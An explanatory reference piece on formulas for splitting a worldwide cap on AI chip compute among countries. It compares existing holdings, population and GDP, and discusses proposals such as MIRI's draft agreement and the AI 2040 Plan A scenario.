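# Formulas for dividing a global AI compute cap among countries: existing holdings, population, GDP and blends

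## What a national compute quota divides, and the figures used to compare formulas

A national compute quota is the amount of AI computing power that one country may hold under an agreed worldwide limit. Compute means the processing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Training with more compute has generally produced more capable systems, so developers have bought more of it. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). People who want governments to slow or bound AI development have therefore focused on limiting chips. No treaty yet does this, and countries have not agreed on any quotas. If they did agree on a worldwide limit, they would need a rule for dividing it, and the obvious options (existing chips, population, economic output or some mixture)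 give very different quotas.

### Chips, and the unit for counting them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once. Training or running a model consists mostly of such operations. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known AI chips. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Chips from these five companies account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry.

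AI chips are easier to count than software or data, which anyone can copy. They are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes. Nearly all the advanced ones pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so their shipments appear in customs records.

A simple tally of chips would mislead, though, because some are many times more powerful than others. By number of chips, China has about 18% of the world total. By computing power it has about 10%, because its companies rely more on weaker models, as 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from Taipei using Epoch AI's figures. Analysts therefore convert every chip into a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion works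 like this:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers the chip handles. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100e. US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations by the number of bits. Epoch AI finds that the choice of unit rarely changes the comparison much, because halving the precision usually doubles a chip's speed.

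Both units are based on specifications on paper, but running a large model depends on memory and on the links between chips as well as on raw arithmetic. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over one year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A cap set in H100e would limit compute capacity but leave manufacturers free to keep improving the capacity to run agents.

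### Stock, additions or training runs

A cap could apply to the world's total stock of chips, to the chips that buyers add each year, or to the size of a single training run.

A limit on training runs caps the number of operations anyone may use to train one model. It does not require national shares, because the same cap applies to a laboratory in Texas and one in Hangzhou. A country with many chips can train many models, each within the cap.

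A cap on the stock limits how much AI work the world can do at any moment, whether that work is one huge training run or millions of conversations with chatbots. Here somebody has to say who may hold what. In general form,

quota = share × cap, or qᵢ = sᵢ × C,

where C is the cap (the agreed worldwide limit on compute), sᵢ is country i's share, and qᵢ is its quota, the amount it may hold. The shares of all countries add up to one. When a rule uses a single measure, such as population, a country's share is its own figure divided by the world total. The two factors are separable, which is convenient for negotiators: they can raise or lower C as views of the danger change without reopening the quarrel over shares.

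A cap on yearly additions has the same form, with C standing for the new chips allowed in a year. Its effect on the balance between countries is much slower, because everyone keeps what they already have until it wears out. If the world scraps a fixed fraction d of its chips each year and replaces exactly that many, a country's share of the stock after t years is

sᵢ + (hᵢ − sᵢ) × (1 − d)ᵗ,

where hᵢ is its share of the stock at the start. Take a country that starts with 72% of the world's chips and receives 26% of the new ones. If a fifth of all chips go out of service each year, it still has 41% of the stock after five years. If only a tenth do, it has 53%. How long AI chips last is a matter of controversy; Epoch AI says only that they generally survive for several years. The examples that follow all use a cap on the stock, where the choice of shares bites at once.

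Every formula also needs a base date, the date or period whose figures fix the shares. The choice of date matters little for population but more for chips. By 何's figures, the United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% over the whole period since 2022. Under a rule based on existing chips, each month's delay in the base date would therefore add a little to the American share.

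### Five groups, four measures

The table gives the inputs for the United States, China, the European Union's 27 members, India and all other countries, as percentages of the world total.

| Group | AI chip holdings (2022 to 2026) | Population (2025) | Market-rate GDP (2025) | PPP GDP (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4.2 | 26.1 | 14.7 |
| China | 10 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 19.7 |
| European Union | 4 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
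| India | 1 | 17.8 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Rest of the world | 13 | 55.3 | 35.8 | 43.0 |

Holdings are the AI chips located in a country, so a data centre that an American company builds in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. The American and Chinese figures come from customs and production records. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in November that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These figures measure deliveries, but they can stand in for the stock because the market has grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the chips in existence.

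An older estimate, made by Epoch AI in May 2025, gave China 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and the United States about three-quarters. That estimate came from a list of known sites, so the difference between it and the newer 10% does not show that China's share fell. China's share also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts it at about 11% by electrical power and about 5% in H100e.

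The European and Indian figures are less certain. Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of world compute, but it includes Norway and Britain, so the EU's share must be smaller. A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, also shows the EU at under 5%. The table's 4% is an estimate from those two sources. India's 1% is a rough assumption. The country has at least five data centres capable of advanced AI work, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Its biggest projects were still plans when Epoch AI listed them. One of those, a site that Reliance Industries planned for 2027 in Jamnagar, would hold about 1.1 million H100e, several times the table's figure for all of India.

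The last row also groups together countries with very unequal holdings. Only 32 countries host data centres of the kind that advanced AI needs, and more than 150 have none, according to University of Oxford research reported by ITU. Most of the rest of the world's 13% is therefore in a few countries.

The population column uses mid-2025 figures from the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, and the GDP columns use the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025. Market-rate GDP converts each country's output into dollars at exchange rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP) GDP adjusts for price differences, so that a haircut in Delhi counts for about as much as one in Chicago. This is why India's share is more than twice as large in the PPP column as in the market-rate column. The IMF revises both series twice a year, and the decimals matter little. Market-rate shares can move by a percentage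 point or more when exchange rates change, so a treaty that used them would have to name the edition as well as the year.

The choice among these four measures changes some shares much more than others. The US share is 17 times as large on its most favourable measure as on its least favourable. The ratio is about 18 for India and between four and five for the EU. China's share stays between 10% and 20% on all four, so the choice matters far less to China than to the United States or India, at least in terms of chips.

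### How large the stock is, and a cap of 20 million

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the global computing power of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100e. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were in operation at that point, and if it takes two, about 12 million. A treaty would have to say whether it limits all chips sold or only those in operation. The difference, four to eight million H100e in transit or awaiting installation, is more than all the computing power China had. The total is an estimate, and for most of its figures on chip sales, Epoch AI gives ranges whose upper end is about twice the lower.

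The worked examples use a cap of 20 million H100e, the size of that end-2025 stock, so each percentage point of share equals 200,000 H100e. For comparison with each formula's quotas, applying the holdings column to the same total gives the United States 14.4 million H100e, China 2 million, the EU 800,000, India 200,000 and the rest of the world 2.6 million.

The actual stock is now well above that number, having tripled during 2025. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, but the quantities are now far larger. The main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, going by the totals in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If sales have grown about 26% each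 quarter since, which is equivalent to 2.5-fold a year, they added about 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. The stock would have passed 40 million by the end of September and would stand at roughly 50 million in early December.

This is an extrapolation, but other evidence points to a similar scale. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres, some running and some unfinished, represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of deployed AI compute. Taken at face value, those figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e in July, which is higher than the extrapolation gives for that month. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in a single quarter of 2026, a tenth of the example cap. Epoch AI has listed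 a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, with a notional completion date of 2030, at 20 million H100e, which equals the entire example cap, though this figure is a very rough conversion from the site's planned power supply.

A country is over its quota when its holdings exceed its share of the cap, so the level of the cap matters as well as the shares. In symbols, the country is over quota when hᵢ × S > sᵢ × C, where S is the world stock, hᵢ is the country's share of that stock, C is the cap and sᵢ is the country's share of the cap.

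If the cap equals the stock, the total excess in countries above their quotas equals the unused room in the others. Shares in proportion to existing holdings would then require no cuts, while any other shares would require some countries to cut their compute to make room for increases elsewhere. If the cap is below the stock, the world as a whole has to cut. With 50 million H100e in existence and a cap of 20 million, owners would have to switch off, dismantle or destroy three-fifths of the world's AI compute. Even the formula most favorable to the United States would take it from about 36 million H100e to 14.4 million. A country with few chips and a large share could still buy more while other countries scrapped theirs.

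A cap above the existing stock might be painless for a while. A limit of 100 million H100e, set today, would leave room for another 50 million, which buyers would fill in about nine months at the present pace. But a high cap does not by itself bring every country under its quota. A country with 72% of the chips and a 26% share of the cap fits within its quota only if the cap is nearly 2.8 times the stock. With a 4.2% share, the cap would have to be 17 times the stock.

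Assuming that the stock and the cap are both 20 million excludes these effects, so any gap between a country's holdings and its quota comes from the formula alone. As a result, the examples understate the cuts that a cap of that size would require in December 2026.

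## What proposals for a global compute cap say about national shares

Most proposals for a global limit on AI compute set the same limit on the size of training runs for everyone, which avoids the question of how to divide compute among countries. The main exception is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which countries cap compute itself and agree on each country's share.

### Ceilings on training runs

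Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil have drafted a treaty centered on a ceiling for training runs. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a policy paper, explains the reasoning behind such a ceiling. Governments would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training. Miotti describes this as about the size of ChatGPT. Regulators would supervise training above a lower "danger" threshold and leave smaller runs unregulated. The only exception to the ceiling would be a multinational research consortium staffed by scientists from all the signatory countries.

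A limit on the compute used in each training run needs no national shares, because one country's runs don't reduce what other countries may use. Under a cap on the total stock of compute, negotiators could auction permits worldwide or give them to whoever applies first, without setting national shares. Either method would still divide the stock among countries, favoring the richest bidders or the fastest applicants.

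The ceiling is the same for every training run, but countries with more chips can do more runs at once. A cluster of 1,000 H100s working at half its peak 8-bit speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. With the holdings used in the worked examples, the United States could run 14,400 such clusters at once, China 2,000 and India 200. A ceiling on training runs therefore leaves the market's distribution of chips in place. Grandfathering would do nearly the same, but under a ceiling on runs countries remain free to buy more chips.

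The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has a stricter version. Its researchers want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some models that were already public in 2025 had used more compute than the upper threshold allows, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

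Unlike Miotti, they also propose rules for the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the prohibited scale, so cheating with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be slow. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones as they left the factories.

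All these limits apply to individual training runs or clusters, not to countries. Still, the monitoring would give governments most of what they need to run a quota system, because they would know how many chips each country had and where. If they later decided to cap the total, they would still need a formula for dividing it among countries.

The MIRI agreement does allocate authority. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI development might join them. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of geopolitical reality, and add that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties have to consent. They propose encouraging other countries to join the agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions available if that fails.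 Offering infrastructure raises the question of shares again on a small scale, since someone has to decide how much each country can use. That decision would presumably fall to the United States and China, which already have most of the chips.

A halt to large training runs also affects countries differently. Existing AI applications would stay in use, so companies that had trained large models before the halt would keep an asset that newcomers could not lawfully reproduce. But the leading country would lose its chance to extend its lead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

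### Plan A's 35/20/45 split

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, published Plan A as a sequel to *AI 2027*, its forecast of an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. The group's *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040, and most other countries join them in a group called the Consortium.

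The deal does not require national shares in its first year. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors check the declarations, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute, which is as much as all of India holds in the worked examples. Shares become unavoidable when the Consortium countries decide how fast the world may add chips and robots.

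In the main text of the AI 2040 scenario, countries agree that the United States may have 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from the Japanese consulting company TIMEWELL. The 45% goes "primarily to nuclear powers and countries with datacenters or semiconductor manufacturing". A footnote gives Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, India, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan as examples.

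Under the example cap of 20 million H100e, this split would give the United States 7 million, China 4 million and the rest of the world, including the EU and India, 9 million. American holdings would fall by about half, from 14.4 million. China's would double, and the rest of the world's would grow to two and a half times their current size.

No formula based on the four measures in this reference gives the United States 35% and China 20%. China's 20% is slightly more than its share on any of the four, the highest being 19.7% of PPP GDP. The American 35% lies between its 26.1% of market-rate GDP and its 72% of chips, so a blend would have to give some weight to existing chips, which lowers China's share. A blend that gives the United States exactly 35% can give China at most about 16%. The scenario's deal takes place several years from now, when holdings may be different, but the split looks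 more like the result of a negotiation than of a formula. The criteria for the remaining 45% also suggest a negotiation, because nuclear weapons, data centres and chip factories are all sources of leverage. A populous country with none of them would have little claim. Hamamoto notes that Japan is missing from the examples, though he does not take this to mean that it would get nothing.

A split of this kind is easier to accept when the cap is growing. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage in which the Consortium countries cap their production of compute and robots at fourfold growth a year, and the American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100e and 80 million robots. A country with 72% of the chips fits within a 35% quota once the cap is about 2.06 times the existing global stock. If the cap quadrupled every year, that would take around six months, and no country would have to scrap any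 chips. The United States would have to stop adding chips while others caught up. The effect resembles that of a blended formula that divides only future growth.

The growth rate is somewhat uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, discussed the plan with Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and the interview's summary gives a limit of one doubling a year. That rate and fourfold growth could both be right for different years. If 5 billion H100e is 35% of the world total in 2032, the total is about 14 billion. Two doublings would bring it to 57 billion in 2034, close to the 60 billion Hamamoto reports for that year, while two years of fourfold growth would bring it to about 230 billion. Fourfold growth fits better before 2032, because one of the declaration thresholds Hamamoto lists implies a world total of about 280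 million when the deal begins, and reaching 14 billion three years later takes growth of about 3.7-fold a year. At a doubling a year, the United States would need a little over a year to fit within its quota.

Under Plan A's deal, governments also allocate compute within their countries by auctioning permits, and they pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend, according to Buteau in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*. A national share is therefore worth money as well as computing power. An American adult's dividend starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and then $9,000. Hamamoto reports that the authors call this gap "a concession to political reality" and do not consider it fair. The dividend gap is much wider than the compute gap. With 2025 populations, a 35% share gives the United States about 12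 times as much compute per person as the rest of the world, but its dividend is 37 times as large in 2032 and about 110 times as large in 2035.

The scheme would also have to count chips by owner. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, as a safeguard against cheating. If the deal collapsed, each power could try to seize the other's chips, and the owner would destroy them to prevent this, an arrangement known as mutually assured compute destruction. If chips were counted by location, as they are in the worked examples, China's new data centres would count towards Canada's quota.

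### Who would settle the disputes

*Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the scenario but expects the caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because the United States and China have no Schelling point, an obvious solution that both would settle on without argument. A limit per person would cut into China's lead, and the United States would object to caps based on the numbers each country has at the time.

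That objection concerns robots, where China is ahead. The United States is ahead in compute, with 72% of the chips, and would gain from a rule based on existing holdings, while China has four times the population and would do better under a per-person rule. Each government would therefore want opposite rules for chips and robots. This may be a reason to negotiate the two together, as the scenario's countries do, because a single split for both would require each side to give something up where it is strong. The reviewer would rather leave robots out of the main deal and return to them a year or two later, which would simplify the talks but remove the most obvious thing China has to trade.

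Even if countries agreed on the numbers, someone would still have to decide how many H100e a new chip design counts for, or whether a country has exceeded its quota. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues more broadly that Plan A contains only half of a deal, because it has plenty of detail on how governments would see each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but almost none on how they would settle disagreements before reaching that point.

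The critic takes an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The Consortium generally bans whatever a majority of nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic sees this as the same contest of strength that would have taken place without an agreement. States sign agreements to narrow what they can fight about, as members of the World Trade Organization did when they accepted its procedure for trade disputes. A government would hesitate to put a large part of its economy within a rival's reach without knowing what steps must come before anyone uses that power.

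The critic also doubts that the gap is an oversight, because a procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither would want to give other countries a tie-breaking vote.

One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that he thought they had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose a better arrangement, which the team would gladly adopt if it worked. Even without one, he argued, transparency and mutual vulnerability with case-by-case bargaining would significantly improve on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, and that either power might use the threat of destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for instance, might calculate that it depends less on AI chips than the United States and would come out ahead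 if both lost theirs.

The shares set by the formula would affect how stable the deal was, as well as how fair it looked. A country with 35% of the world's compute has more to lose from mutual destruction than one with 20%, at least if their economies depend on compute to a similar degree.

The author's reply is reasonable for decisions about research, which regulators can make case by case, but weaker for quotas. Companies use quotas to plan data centres years ahead, so a quota that any powerful state can reopen through threats is much less useful to everyone else.

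Séb Krier, who once worked on AI for the British government, criticized Plan A as central planning in which a small elite caps global compute and creates artificial scarcity. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that there is no global planner. It says American and Chinese regulators coordinate to ban plainly dangerous research, and the public can inspect the evidence. Kokotajlo likewise told Rodriguez that each country would regulate its own companies. On this account there is no world regulator, but national regulators cannot each choose their own country's share of a common cap, so they would still need to decide the split jointly.

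### Could any split satisfy both Washington and Beijing?

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that such a decision is possible. The plan would give China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the technological frontier. The terms that would make it attractive in Beijing are also the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman argues that better verification does not solve this problem, because it can show whether a state is keeping its obligations but cannot make a bad bargain acceptable.

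Applied to quotas, the argument has a simple form. Suppose the United States would refuse any share smaller than a, China any share smaller than b, and the two would have to leave at least r for other countries to keep them in the agreement. A deal is possible only if

a + b + r ≤ 1.

If r is 45%, as in Plan A, the United States and China have 55% to divide between them. The United States would have to accept less than its present 72% even if China got none of it.

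Friedman is in effect claiming that the three minimum shares add up to more than 100%. He may well be right, but he does not estimate them, and each depends on what a government expects to happen without a deal. The Plan A author noted in the same comment exchange that the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. A government that feared losing control of its own AI systems might also accept a smaller share than one that worried only about its rival.

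The ratio between American and Chinese compute may matter more to the two countries than either share. The United States now has about seven times as much compute as China. Under Plan A it would have 1.75 times as much. The plan also makes AI research public, so American companies could no longer rely on secret algorithms to make up for the smaller lead, and compute would account for more of whatever advantage remained. The US government would therefore find this split harder to accept than the same split under a treaty that limited chips but left research private. China would be agreeing to stay behind in compute while its industry was still growing.

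Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU also have leverage and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology, so the two powers cannot set r as they please. He would start with narrower steps that don't require a formula, such as notifications, limited access to declared civilian clusters and conditional relief from export controls.

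The scenario's authors individually give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening. Friedman reports that they estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

During 2026 the discussion moved towards measures that one country could take first. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. Hamamoto reports that in August the AI Futures Project suggested minimum allocations of compute, for example 70% to serving outside users and 25% to transparent safety work. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that leading laboratories use around half their compute for AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly.

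These percentages divide compute between uses, not between countries. Like a ceiling on training runs, they could apply everywhere without negotiated national shares, and they would preserve existing differences between countries. With the holdings in the worked examples, a 10% limit on research would allow 1.44 million H100e in the United States and 200,000 in China.

In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". By November and December the United States and China were discussing guardrails for AI, and AI companies had made their own proposals on pacing, but none of this included national quotas. The closest any government has come to setting compute amounts by country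 is the US chip export rules of 2025 and 2026, which govern sales abroad and don't limit America's own holdings.

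## Quotas in proportion to existing chips

The least disruptive way to divide a cap is to let every country keep the share it already has, a rule known as grandfathering. A country's share is its holdings divided by the world's holdings:

sᵢ = Hᵢ ÷ H, so qᵢ = (Hᵢ ÷ H) × C,

where Hᵢ is the country's stock of AI chips on the base date, H is the world's stock on that date and C is the cap. The table applies this to the example cap of 20 million H100e. Its last two columns assume that the world's stock has reached 50 million, roughly the level of December 2026, with the shares unchanged.

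| Group | Share (%) | Quota (million H100e) | Holdings if the stock is 50 million | Cut required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 14.4 | 36.0 | 21.6 |
| China | 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| European Union | 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| India | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rest of the world | 13 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

If the cap is below the existing stock, every country cuts its holdings by the same percentage, 1 − C ÷ H, which is 60% in the table. No country has to cut if the cap equals the stock.

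An equal percentage leaves some groups with very little. The EU's 800,000 H100e would be less than the capacity of one American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Colossus 2 at about 14 times the 81,000 H100e of Huawei's flagship data centre, or about 1.1 million. India's planned Jamnagar site is about the same size. With a 1% share, India could open it only if the global cap were at least 110 million H100e, and at that minimum it would have to switch off all its other chips.

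### Location, ownership and use

"Holdings" can mean the chips located in a country, owned by its companies or used by its companies. Suppose an American company owns 200,000 H100e in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer. Those chips add one percentage point to Malaysia's share if chips are counted by location, to the American share if they are counted by owner, and to China's share if they are counted by user.

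Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw a similar distinction for the whole AI industry. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they count one position by headquarters and four by territory. They add that neither kind of link establishes government control on its own. This matters for a treaty because a government can only promise to limit chips that it can order someone to switch off.

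Location is the easiest thing for inspectors to check, and it fits the customs records behind the 72% and 10% in the table. Counting chips by location would also give host countries a valuable quota. If the American company later shipped its chips home, Malaysia would keep the quota and the United States would have to fit the chips within its own.

Even when chips are counted by location, some cases are hard to decide. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval for large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips equal 3% of the example cap. Hong Kong is part of China but a separate customs territory, and nobody was using the chips. A treaty would have to specify whether such chips count.

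Counting chips by owner raises the American share a little and appears to halve China's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. xAI owned roughly another 3%, so American companies owned at least 74%, before counting smaller cloud companies. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Under the example cap, China's quota would be about 1 million H100e instead of 2 million.

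The counting rule probably explains little of that drop, because most chips that Chinese companies own are likely in China, and foreign companies probably own few of the AI chips there. The two figures come from different data, and the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which could account for much of the drop.

Ownership is also hard to define. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria, because some data centres have outside investors or belong to joint ventures. A treaty would need such criteria. It would also need a rule for takeovers, since the sale of one company could shift a million H100e from one country's total to another's even if the chips stayed where they were.

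The third option, use, comes closest to governments' concern about who gets to build and run powerful systems, but it is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e, nearly all of it rented. Because its main suppliers are also American, assigning this compute to OpenAI instead of to them leaves the US total the same. National totals do change when Chinese companies rent compute abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the matter.

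American rules generally permitted such renting in early 2026. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Michael Parekh, 2026) reports that Washington moved to block it in November. A use-based quota with a base date in October could therefore give China more than one with a base date in December. Cloud customers can change from hour to hour, and one chip may process requests from users in a dozen countries in a minute. No public dataset breaks down the world's compute by the nationality of its users, so a use-based rule would have to start from the cloud companies' records.

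### Smuggled chips

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e reaching China this way by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million).

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that people or companies diverted chips to China, or that chips were missing from the data centres of the company that imported them. These cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, and two of them make up about nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000. The biggest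 unknown is the share of diverted compute that has come to light. Epoch AI guesses that it is about a quarter, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Chinese customs may therefore have recorded some of the smuggled chips on arrival, in which case the 10% in the location figures could already include them. Adding the smuggling estimate to that 10% would risk counting them twice.

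It is safer to add the smuggled chips to the ownership figure. The next table puts that figure at 5%, or 1 million H100e. The world total stays at 20 million because the manufacturers' sales already include the smuggled chips, so the adjustment only changes who is counted as owning them.

| Smuggled chips included | China's holdings (million H100e) | China's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 5.0 |
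| Low estimate (290,000) | 1.29 | 6.5 |
| Median (660,000) | 1.66 | 8.3 |
| High estimate (1.6 million) | 2.60 | 13.0 |

China's quota therefore varies by a factor of 2.6, depending on how many undeclared chips are attributed to it. Every H100e added to China's total is subtracted from that of another country, probably one where the smugglers registered their front companies.

A treaty that credits these chips would reward purchases that broke American law, which Congress would find hard to accept. But refusing to credit them would give China a reason to hide them. On the median estimate, China would hold 1.66 million H100e against a quota of 1 million, so if it disclosed them all, it would have to give up 40% of its compute. The other parties would therefore begin the agreement knowing that China might be hiding more than 3% of the world's stock, three times the margin that the governments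 in the Plan A scenario accept. Beijing would also point out that selling these chips is legal within China.

Negotiators could offer an amnesty, with full or partial credit for any chip declared by a deadline and none for chips found afterwards. At half credit, China's quota on the median estimate would be 1.33 million H100e. It would still have to give up a fifth of its compute, which would reduce the temptation to hide chips but not remove it. Full credit would remove it, but everyone else would lose 3.3 percentage points. That loss seems small compared with starting a verification system with many chips undeclared.

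### Rated and real performance

Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that the company's disclosures put each chip at about 0.76 H100e. That is about 690,000 H100e on paper. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power by rated speed, but Epoch AI cautions that rated speed may not match performance in practice.

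Suppose, for illustration, that Huawei's chips do 60% as much useful work per rated operation as Nvidia's. Those 910Cs would then be worth about 410,000 H100e, and measuring real performance would lower China's share of a stock of 20 million H100e by about 1.4 percentage points. China might not object if the treaty also used real performance to check compliance, because the same chips would then use up less of its quota.

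The choice of unit matters more when owners replace their chips. A quota set in rated H100e lets a country scrap Huawei chips and buy Nvidia chips with the same total rating, which in this example would give it two-thirds more useful compute without breaching the limit. China could do this only if the US let it buy the Nvidia chips. Chinese chipmakers don't yet offer such an upgrade. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the throughput of an H100, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

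Testing chips' real performance would be fairer than using their rated speed, but the results depend on the software, the workload and how the chips are connected. Every new chip would lead to a technical dispute with thousands of H100e at stake. Rated speed is a crude measure, but anyone can look it up, which is a considerable advantage in a treaty.

### The base date

Moving the reference date by a year matters little in most quota systems, but it can greatly change quotas based on existing chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 70% of capacity at any moment, so the quotas would mostly reflect who bought chips in the past year.

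Take a country with share h of the present stock that receives share a of new chips. If the stock grows by a factor g and no chips retire, its new share is

(h + a × (g − 1)) ÷ g.

If the United States kept taking 78% of new chips, as in the first half of 2026, while the global stock grew 2.5-fold over a year, its share of the stock would rise from 72% to 75.6%. Under the example cap, setting the base date a year later would then raise the US quota by 720,000 H100e, more than three times India's quota, and cut the combined quota of all other countries by 13%. Governments might also buy chips in the meantime to raise their baselines.

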